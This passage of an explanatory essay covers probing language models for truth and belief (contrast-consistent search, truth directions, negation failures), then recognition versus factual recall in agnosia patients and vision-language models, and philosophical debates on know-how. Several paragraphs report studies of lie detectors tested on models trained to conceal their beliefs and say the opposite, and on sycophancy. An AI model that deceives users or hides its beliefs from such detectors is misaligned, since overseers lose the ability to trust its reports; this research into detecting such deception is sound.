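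When a model is mistaken, a probe can't match both the truth and the model's view. Suppose the model has learned the wrong thing about 10 of 100 statements. A probe that reported the model's view perfectly would match 90 of the true labels. A probe that matched 95 would be more accurate, but it would misreport the model's view at least five times.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare such a probe to someone who successfully forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them.

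It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses a representation of grammatical number. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of changing a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, which should make the model prefer "is" to "are". By contrast, making a model treat a statement as false has no single expected effect on its behavior, because a model needs accurate information whether it is deceiving people or informing them.

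### Finding truth without labels

Researchers have no labels for training a probe when they want to know what a model has learned about questions they cannot answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that uses logic instead of labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

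CCS takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the average "No" activations from each x⁻, since otherwise a probe could just detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

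loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the second term penalizes a probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the loss is 0.

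The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because answering every question wrong would also give a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate, so the accuracy they report cannot fall below 50%. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten collections of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

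They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same model, the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have kept the right answers even when its output was wrong, though this result comes from a single model.

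### What else would pass?

Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, using plain factual sentences and the same sentences with "not" added. Their probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without "not" and 0.035 to sentences with it. It was detecting negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide it. Because one sentence in each pair contains "not", a probe that detects negation can reach a nearly perfect loss.

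Training with labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. It was right about 82% of the time on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some other negated statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

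More varied training data might help, but they argue that it can never rule out every other property a probe might be detecting instead of truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well.

For CCS, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something stronger. Take any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let f be 1 if it has the feature and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f has a loss of

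[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + [min(f, 1 − f)]² = 0

So the loss cannot favor truth over the number of letters. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that the probe could be linear. But if CCS works, it must be because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, not because truth is consistent.

They then made other features prominent. In a task that involved classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and get a high loss. To use the random word and still get a low loss, a probe would have to detect a combination, "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Many CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did this. These probes predicted the random word perfectly but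 classified the reviews no better than chance.

In a more natural version, the prompt for each review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned whether the answer agreed with Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so tracking her opinion would help a model predict text, which makes the result less damning. But this is still a case in which someone would want to know the model's view rather than Alice's.

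Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction along which the pairs differ most. That method does not use consistency, but in the original experiments it was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS.

### The case for truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered some of these objections with better data. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with their negations, and ran them through three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Their simplest probe uses the direction from the model's average activation on false statements to its average on true ones.

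"The Geometry of Truth" first considers whether such a probe might only detect likely text. It uses statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", for which truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89, because the model gives "nose" a high probability even after "does not mean". Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements, while probes trained on true and false statements, including some negated ones, did well.

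In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers also worked on Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. That classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. True statements about numbers and true translations share no obvious superficial property.

The training data for these probes included both "larger than" and "smaller than". Probes trained only on "larger than" were less accurate on the Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one of these probes scored 0.07 on "smaller than", getting nearly everything wrong. It had probably learned to detect whether the first number was larger, rather than whether the sentence was true. The two always coincide in "larger than" sentences, so the probe could still score perfectly on its training data. In the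 70-billion-parameter model, the score on "smaller than" was 0.55.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and measured P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). They then added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements, to see whether the model would treat them as true:

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

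D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. The measured effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was also 0.85 when the simple direction was trained on statements about cities and their negations. With training on statements about cities alone, the effect was 0.77 for the simple direction but only 0.13 for a direction found by logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown which one had found something the model uses.

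A direction derived from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth. This may be because truth and likelihood nearly always agree for these Spanish statements. The effect alone does not show that the direction represents truth.

### How far do truth directions transfer?

Bürger and colleagues later suggested why probes fail on negated statements. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one with "not". The activations then contain

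h = t g + t s q

where *g* and *q* are two directions. The sign of t s is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because adding "not" changes both t and s. So *q* indicates whether Paris and France belong together, while *g* indicates whether the statement is true. A probe trained only on statements without "not" will point along g + q. If the two directions are at right angles, its score is

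t (|g|² + |q|²) without "not", and t (|g|² − |q|²) with "not"

If *q* is stronger than *g*, the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both parts across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal at about 0.33, and in the middle layers *g* accounted for more. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked nearly all false negated statements above true ones between layers 4 and 10, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers.

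The choice of layers probably doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used three of the last nine layers of their model, where *g* should have been dominant. The model itself may matter more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, an older model.

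The best evidence of transfer between topics is that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also works on statements about cities. Poulis and colleagues measured how often the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.96 at layer 25, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. But adding this question also made the truth direction for cities almost perpendicular to the one found without it.

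Probes transferred poorly when the statements required counting, such as "Exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations for lists of five contained information about the right answer, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

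Results from a larger model are similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth, and each probe worked well on the other four types. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to these types. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and the paper concludes that the model has truth directions that work across domains.

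A probe trained on several topics can succeed on all of them even if the model has no single representation of truth. Suppose a model represents each statement as a pair of numbers. For statements about cities, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 0. For statements about sums, the second number is 1 or −1 and the first is 0. A probe trained on cities has the direction (1, 0) and gives every sum a score of 0. A probe trained on both has the direction (1, 1) and is always right, although the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Success on a topic absent from the training data is therefore better evidence of a single representation than success on a mixture of training topics.

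*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports separate directions for different tasks, and probes trained on one task often fail on others. But it studies whether the model's own answers are correct, which a model may represent differently from the truth of a statement it is given.

The results for changes of wording are worse. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, putting the words in an unusual order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. In all four model families they tested, the probes separated true from false less well as the text became less like the models' ordinary training text. They had retrained the probes on the altered text, so the decline was not just a result of applying old probes to unfamiliar sentences.

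In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own true-or-false judgments got worse even faster than the probes did. So the typos and translations seem to affect the model's access to the fact, and the probes' decline may accurately reflect this. A person who knows that Tripoli is in Libya can usually recognize the fact in an oddly ordered sentence, but a language model's ability to do so seems to depend more on familiar wording.

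### A detector of what?

A truth direction is a feature detector, since it responds to the statement in the current input. But it can separate "Tripoli is in Libya" from "Tripoli is in Peru" only if the model's weights have already supplied information about Tripoli. A truth probe that passes the checks for wording and transfer is therefore good evidence that the model has the fact, although the direction stores no facts about any city.

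It is harder to show that the direction represents what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out more generally that if a probe is trained while the model follows instructions, and the prescribed answer is always the true one, the training data cannot show whether the probe has learned to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. The only way to find out is to test cases in which the two differ.

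Role-play provides such cases. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may write that the moon landings never happened, and a probe could classify this as false, or as true for the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing such characters and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

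Models trained to conceal their beliefs provide an even more direct test of probes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to say the opposite of beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. Probes had worked better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they became much less accurate on these 13 models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

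These failures show that most existing probes have learned a feature that usually, but not always, goes with truth. They don't show that the models lack beliefs, because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out, one probe can fail even when another linear probe could read the truth from the same activations. For simple statements in the middle layers of a capable model, the learned feature is more abstract than wording or likelihood, and Marks and Tegmark's shifts suggest that the model uses it when asked to judge a statement. This is some evidence of belief, but only for that narrow use.

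ROME, which edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, would allow a sharper test. After the edit, a probe that tracks what the model represents as true should start to accept "The Space Needle is in Paris", while a probe that tracks the actual truth in some other way should still reject it. A detector of likely text would also accept the sentence, so the test should include a negated version, "The Space Needle is not in Seattle". The edited model might still assign "Seattle" a low probability there, but a probe that tracks what the model represents as true should accept the sentence.

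## Can recognition and factual recall come apart?

We can look for knowledge inside a network with probes and edits, but we can also learn from failures. If someone can no longer recognize a violin by sight but can still explain what violins are for, then recognition needs something that factual recall doesn't, or at least needs more of it. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation.

A one-way dissociation like this is fairly weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different things, because one task may just be harder. Suppose both abilities depend on a single resource, which is at 1 in a healthy brain. Recognizing a violin takes at least 0.7, and recalling what violins are for takes at least 0.4. An injury that reduces the resource to 0.5 will destroy recognition and spare recall.

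No amount of this resource would produce the opposite pattern. If a second patient recognizes violins but can't say what they are for, the two cases form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. Each ability then seems to need something the other doesn't. They might still share most of their machinery, just as two lamps can fail separately but run on the same power supply.

### People who see but do not recognize

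*Assessing higher-order visual functions* defines visual agnosia as a failure to recognize things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. In the associative form, patients perceive an object well, but seeing it does not bring back what they know about it. In the classic description, they can still state facts about the object when told its name. In the apperceptive form, perception is impaired.

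*Radical "Visual Capture" Observed in a Patient with Severe Visual Agnosia* (Takaiwa, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2003) describes a 79-year-old woman who had had a stroke. She identified 16 of 20 everyday objects by touch but only 6 by sight, so she must still have known what most of them were. When she could both look and touch, she identified only 5, although relying on her hands should have given her about 16. Her sight seems to have overridden her touch, so her wrong answers in this condition were poor evidence about what she knew.

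A dissociation can reveal damage without identifying what is damaged. Charnallet, Carbonnel and colleagues (2008), in *Associative Visual Agnosia*, report a severe case that standard theories could explain only by assuming damage to two systems, one for the shapes of objects and one for their visual meaning. They suggest instead that memory may consist of particular past episodes, with no abstract store of shapes or meanings. According to *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG*, the division of visual agnosia into two forms is also now in doubt, since it may result from a failure at any of many steps in visual processing.

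Naming is also an unreliable test of recognition. *Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia* describes a patient who had difficulty naming objects by sight but could name them through other senses. The patient performed normally on visual tests and knew about the objects that were difficult to name by sight. An examiner who tested only naming might have mistaken this for agnosia.

Semantic dementia gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and objects mean, and usually impairs their ability to recognize objects too. A patient may be unable to say what a violin is for, and may also come to confuse violins with other instruments. Semantic dementia and associative agnosia therefore do not show a clean two-way dissociation between recognition and factual knowledge. They fit better with the idea that sight and names are separate routes to a shared body of knowledge, where associative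 agnosia blocks the route from sight and semantic dementia damages the knowledge itself.

### Cells that respond to one person

If the two routes meet, some brain cells should respond to both a person's face and their name, as the Halle Berry neuron did. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers record from single cells. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes the most famous result, which Quiroga and colleagues published in 2005. A cell in one patient's medial temporal lobe responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. In later recordings, some cells also responded to spoken names. One of these, described in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to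 her written and spoken name.

Even among selective cells, only a minority respond to both a picture and the matching written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name.

Researchers disagree about what these "concept cells" encode. *An extension of the localist representation theory* defends the view that a cell can stand for a single person or thing. Scientists have called such a cell a grandmother cell since the 1960s, because one would represent your grandmother. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. The Winfrey cell responded weakly to the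 actress Whoopi Goldberg.

The tests also include too few pictures to establish that a cell responds to only one person. Suppose a cell responds to 1% of all the people and things the test subject knows. The chance that none of 80 other pictures would excite it is 0.99⁸⁰, about 45%.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the cells also responded to other pictures, after a delay, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's preferred concept. So a cell can become active because the patient is thinking of Aniston, even when no picture of her is on the screen, which goes beyond detecting something in the present input. But the cell's activity doesn't indicate any fact about Aniston, a limitation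 it shares with CLIP's Spider-Man unit. The study also only recorded the cells' activity, so it doesn't show what a patient would lose without them.

### Familiar names

A language model has to recognize a name before it can retrieve facts about whoever bears it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that indicate whether a name is familiar. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, movies, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the end of each name into features, and scored each feature:

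score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

They reversed the subtraction for unknown names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, because a feature might score well on basketball players and badly on songs. The best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

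Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the answers of the smaller model's chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. When they added the direction for unknown names to its activations, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names made it decline slightly less often, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

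These interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and might also have disturbed other things. Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the direction for unknown names made it decline far less often, which is more convincing evidence. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The direction for unknown names also seems to interfere with recall. It makes the later attention heads that carry facts to the end of the prompt attend less to the name. Recognition and recall are therefore connected in these models, although the familiarity signal contains none of the facts.

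The most interesting case is a familiar name with a missing fact. If a model knows a player's team and position but not his birthplace, a signal that tracks only whether the name is familiar would make it more likely to answer anyway, and it might make up a birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues cannot fully separate recognizing a name from recalling facts about it, because they defined a known name by the facts the model got right. They also found features, apparently for uncertainty, that predict wrong answers, so a model may have information beyond the name's familiarity about whether it can answer correctly.

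### Shown or named

Vision-language models allow a closer comparison with the patients, because researchers can either show the model a thing or name it. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into several hundred lists of numbers. A small network called an adapter then converts these into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the question.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the pictures it named correctly. They then asked factual questions, such as who Robin Williams's spouse was, once with the name and once with the picture and the words "the subject of this image" in place of the name.

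| Model | Entities recognized | Accuracy when named | Accuracy when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The models could name every one of these entities, so failed recognition does not explain the drop. They often had the fact as well, since they gave it in response to the name, but they failed to get from recognizing the entity to retrieving the fact. When the question was about a person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to answer with the person's own name. A few pictures contained clues to the answer, such as a French national team uniform when the question was about an athlete's language. Without such clues, the gap might have been slightly larger.

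In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of four newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. A model passed their recognition test if it said yes to the right name for a picture and no to three wrong ones. If it then got a factual question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

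| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognized | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognized, but wrong even when named | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Recognized, and right only when named | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |

The most common outcome was usually that a model recognized an entity but failed to recall a fact about it. For example, one model confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth, then gave its native range as the East Coast of North America, although the species lives in Europe and Asia.

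The recognition test is rather lenient because the wrong names were chosen at random from the same broad group, so a model might accept "pale tussock moth" for almost any moth. In some of the cases in the last row, the model may have taken the identification from the name instead of making it independently. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the model to produce the name.

Models also often fail to recognize things in pictures that they can describe from their names. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,090 concepts from particular cultures, such as regional dishes and musical instruments. GPT-5.2 gave an acceptable description of 90.5% of them from the name, but its score for recognizing them in pictures was only 44.6%. Larger models improved mainly at describing. Between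 the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the description score rose from 56.2% to 77.4%, while the recognition score rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%.

Nikandrou and colleagues also found that a model's ability to describe a concept correlated only weakly with its ability to recognize it (0.16 to 0.37), and that the correlation was weakest in some of the strongest models. They conclude that the two are largely decoupled. But a correlation of this kind also depends on how many concepts the model can describe:

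r = Δ√(p(1 − p)) / σ

Here *p* is the share of concepts the model can describe, Δ is how much better it recognizes those concepts than the others, and σ is the standard deviation of its recognition scores. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.20 when the model can describe half the concepts and 0.12 when it can describe 90% of them. This effect may partly explain the low correlations for strong models. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the paper's separate recognition scores for the two groups of concepts do not match its overall scores.

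A model can recognize a moth but lack a fact about it, and it can describe the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, but fail to recognize one. This is a kind of two-way dissociation, but it doesn't show that recognition and recall use separate mechanisms. The training data may have contained many pictures of the moth but little text about where it lives, and plenty of text about the instrument but few pictures of it. Disabling part of a single model and comparing the two abilities on the same things would be a closer parallel to brain damage.

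### Does recognition come too late?

The gap in factual recall between entities shown in a picture and entities named in text may come from the order of a model's layers. If the model identifies the pictured entity only in its middle layers, the early layers that add facts about a named subject have already run.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposed a similar explanation for two-step text questions, in which a model must identify one entity before it can look up a fact about that entity. Feeding a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

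*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall from pictures in 14 vision-language models. It compared each model with the language model it was built on or, where there was no separate language model, with the same model working from text. Eleven did worse with pictures. LLaVA-MORE-8B fell from 41% to 23%, and GPT-4o from 77% to 73%. Gemma 3 showed no difference, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model did slightly better with pictures. With 1,000 questions per model, a two-point change could easily be due to chance, so the large drops are more informative than the count of eleven.

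To find out when recognition happens, Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify the pictured object from the activations at the words of the question. In three LLaVA models with large drops, the probes did poorly until the middle or late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no drop, the probes did well from the start.

Next, they took questions that the LLaVA models got wrong but the original language models got right. They recorded the output of the language model's early feed-forward layers as it processed the entity's name, and inserted that output into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted it at random positions.

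That comparison is slightly biased toward the insertion, because the researchers chose the position by estimating which one would most favor the language model's answer. The inserted outputs may also already contain the facts. The experiment therefore shows that the model lacked something these layers normally supply, but not that late recognition was the reason. Copying the model's own later representations of the picture back into earlier layers tests timing more directly, and it corrected only 13%.

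A result from Cohen and colleagues is harder to fit with the timing explanation. When they stopped the language model from updating its representation of a picture after one of the first few layers, it could still identify some of the entities. If late recognition caused the gap, the gap should have been smaller for these entities. But it was larger in LLaVA-MORE, at 18.2 percentage points versus 15.4 for the other entities with CLIP, and 18.3 versus 17.0 with SigLIP.

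One possible reason is that the identity is available early at the picture's positions but reaches the words of the question much later. This would be consistent with the results of Venhoff and colleagues' probes, which examined only the question. The identity might also be in a form that does not match the keys that the early feed-forward layers learned from text.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), a small study mostly of PaliGemma-3B, gives some support to the first idea. PaliGemma's representations of pictures were already meaningful when they entered the language model, and they changed little over the first ten of its 18 layers. But attention from the last word of the prompt to these representations stayed low until near the final layer.

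If the early layers need the entity's name, the model can provide it by writing it down. Venhoff and colleagues let the models do this by prompting them to reason in words before answering. Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% that its language model scored with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 28% to 37%, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't improve. Prompting a model this way resembles telling a patient with agnosia what an object is called, except that the model produces the name itself.

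Nikandrou and colleagues tried to add recognition to models that lacked it. After editing with a method called MEND, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL could name a concept in the training picture 92.3% of the time and in a new picture 85.9% of the time. But when it was shown the training picture and asked a factual question about the concept, it scored only 12.5%. This is partly because the model lacked many of the facts. Even when given the names, it scored only 32.4% on such questions across all the concepts. Still, learning to recognize the concepts seems to have hardly helped it recall facts about them. In a sample of this model's answers before and after editing, 23 changed from wrong to right, 29 changed from right to wrong, and 396 stayed the same.

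They suggest that most of the edits, which changed the second half of the language model, came too late in the network. But retraining the adapter, which comes before the language model, gave scores on these factual questions only two to five points higher than retraining the last layer did. The position of the edits is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Visual information that goes unused

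Vision-language models also fail at tasks that require no facts. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, gave models two photographs of the same scene and asked which of four marked points in the second matched a point in the first. They compared each model's answers with a direct readout of its image encoder, which picks the point whose activations are most similar. With the DINOv2 encoder, the readout was right 81.9% of the time, but the full model using the same encoder was right 17.0% of the time, worse than guessing. In a test of which of two objects was closer to the camera, the readout scored 88.7% and the full model 65.3%. The model scored 59.7% even with a blank picture.

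Similar readouts still worked in the adapter and in most layers of the language model, so the information was still present there. Fu and colleagues then retrained each component in turn, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Retraining the language model generally helped most, which suggests that it had not been using the information from the encoder.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the readout for matching points has the task built into it, while the full model must infer what the marks and letters mean. But optimizing the prompt for each task helped only slightly, so misunderstanding the question is probably not the model's main problem. Like the patient with optic aphasia, the model seems to have visual information that does not reach its answer. Amnesic probing of BERT showed that a probe can also find information that a text model does not use.

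In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors are of this kind. They asked two models about the color, material or shape of an object, such as a traffic light. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its representation of the picture contained evidence for the right answer. The probe found such evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

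Probes can find evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors that are failures to use evidence. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 16% of the errors, and in 70% of the same cases with the object blurred. If it finds nothing at least 70% of the time when the evidence is missing, then the evidence is missing in at most 0.16 / 0.70, or about 23%, of the original errors. At least 77% are therefore failures to use evidence. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

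The probe used object locations marked by people, while the models had to find the objects themselves. Some of the errors may therefore have happened because the model didn't find the traffic light, even though its color was in the representation. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing the model's attention to the marked region. This corrected errors at twice the rate when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise improved the accuracy of several families of models without retraining, by masking the picture to highlight regions that the models' deeper layers had picked out as evidence.

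## Is the ability to recognize something a kind of knowledge?

Most people would say that a patient with visual agnosia who can no longer recognize a violin has lost knowledge of what violins look like. If they are right, the dog-and-fish classifier may have the same sort of knowledge, and the remaining question is how it compares with a stored fact. But recognition might instead be an ability that involves no knowledge, like digesting food, in which case research on dog detectors would be a poor guide to how a network knows anything. Philosophers have argued for decades about which abilities count as knowledge, mostly with people in mind, and their positions lead to quite different conclusions about the classifier.

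### Know-how and facts

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. As Stanley and Williamson describe his view in *Knowing How* (2001), knowing how is an ability, which is a complex of dispositions, while knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. If Ryle is right, recognizing dogs and knowing that dogs have two eyes are at best two different kinds of knowledge.

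Stanley and Williamson hold instead that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, a position called intellectualism. On this view, all knowledge is knowledge of facts. Part of their case is linguistic. Someone who knows where the piano is knows a fact that answers the question "Where is it?" The phrase "knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean knowing a fact that answers "How could I play it?"

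Ryle tried to show that treating know-how as knowledge of facts leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the argument step by step. People use know-how whenever they do anything. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, the argument assumes that using it requires first considering that fact. But considering a fact is also something people do, so it requires more know-how, which means another fact to consider, and so on without end. Carl Ginet replied that people can use their knowledge of a fact without considering it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the knob without thinking about how doors open.

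A language model fits Ginet's reply well. When it answers "Baku", it multiplies its activations by its weights without using other weights to determine how to multiply. The network's fixed arithmetic, which is not a stored fact, does have to apply the weights. But a network with random weights has the same arithmetic, so the arithmetic cannot be what the classifier has learned about dogs.

Ryle's other argument is harder to answer. He pointed out that telling a stupid chess player truths, however many, would not make him a clever one. Similarly, a swimming instructor may point to a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a true answer to the question of how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the beginner has the right fact in the wrong form. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes Stanley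 and Williamson's conditions for "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". Hannah must know of some way *w* that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she must entertain this "under a practical mode of presentation".

Critics suspect that the phrase reintroduces know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into the smallest operations that a system can already perform.

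The classifier has no state about its own method, so it does not meet Stanley and Williamson's conditions. It looks like a good case for Pavese's proposal because it sorts photographs by running a program of multiplications, additions and a rule for negative totals, but running a program is different from knowing that the program is a way to sort photographs. Stanley and Williamson could easily accept that the classifier's sorting is an ability without knowledge, since they deny that doing something entails knowing how to do it. Hannah, for example, digests food but doesn't know how to digest it.

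A text-only language model is more like the beginner at the pool. It can explain that fish have fins and dogs have fur, and that people can tell them apart by looking, but it cannot sort photographs of them.

Ryle's side does not clearly credit the classifier with know-how either. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that an ability alone is not enough, because of an example from Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand how she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, apparently because she can't do it intentionally. The network that identified tench by the anglers' fingers succeeded in a similarly accidental way. But if know-how requires intention, a network that identified tench only by their fins would also lack it, because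 classifiers don't intend anything.

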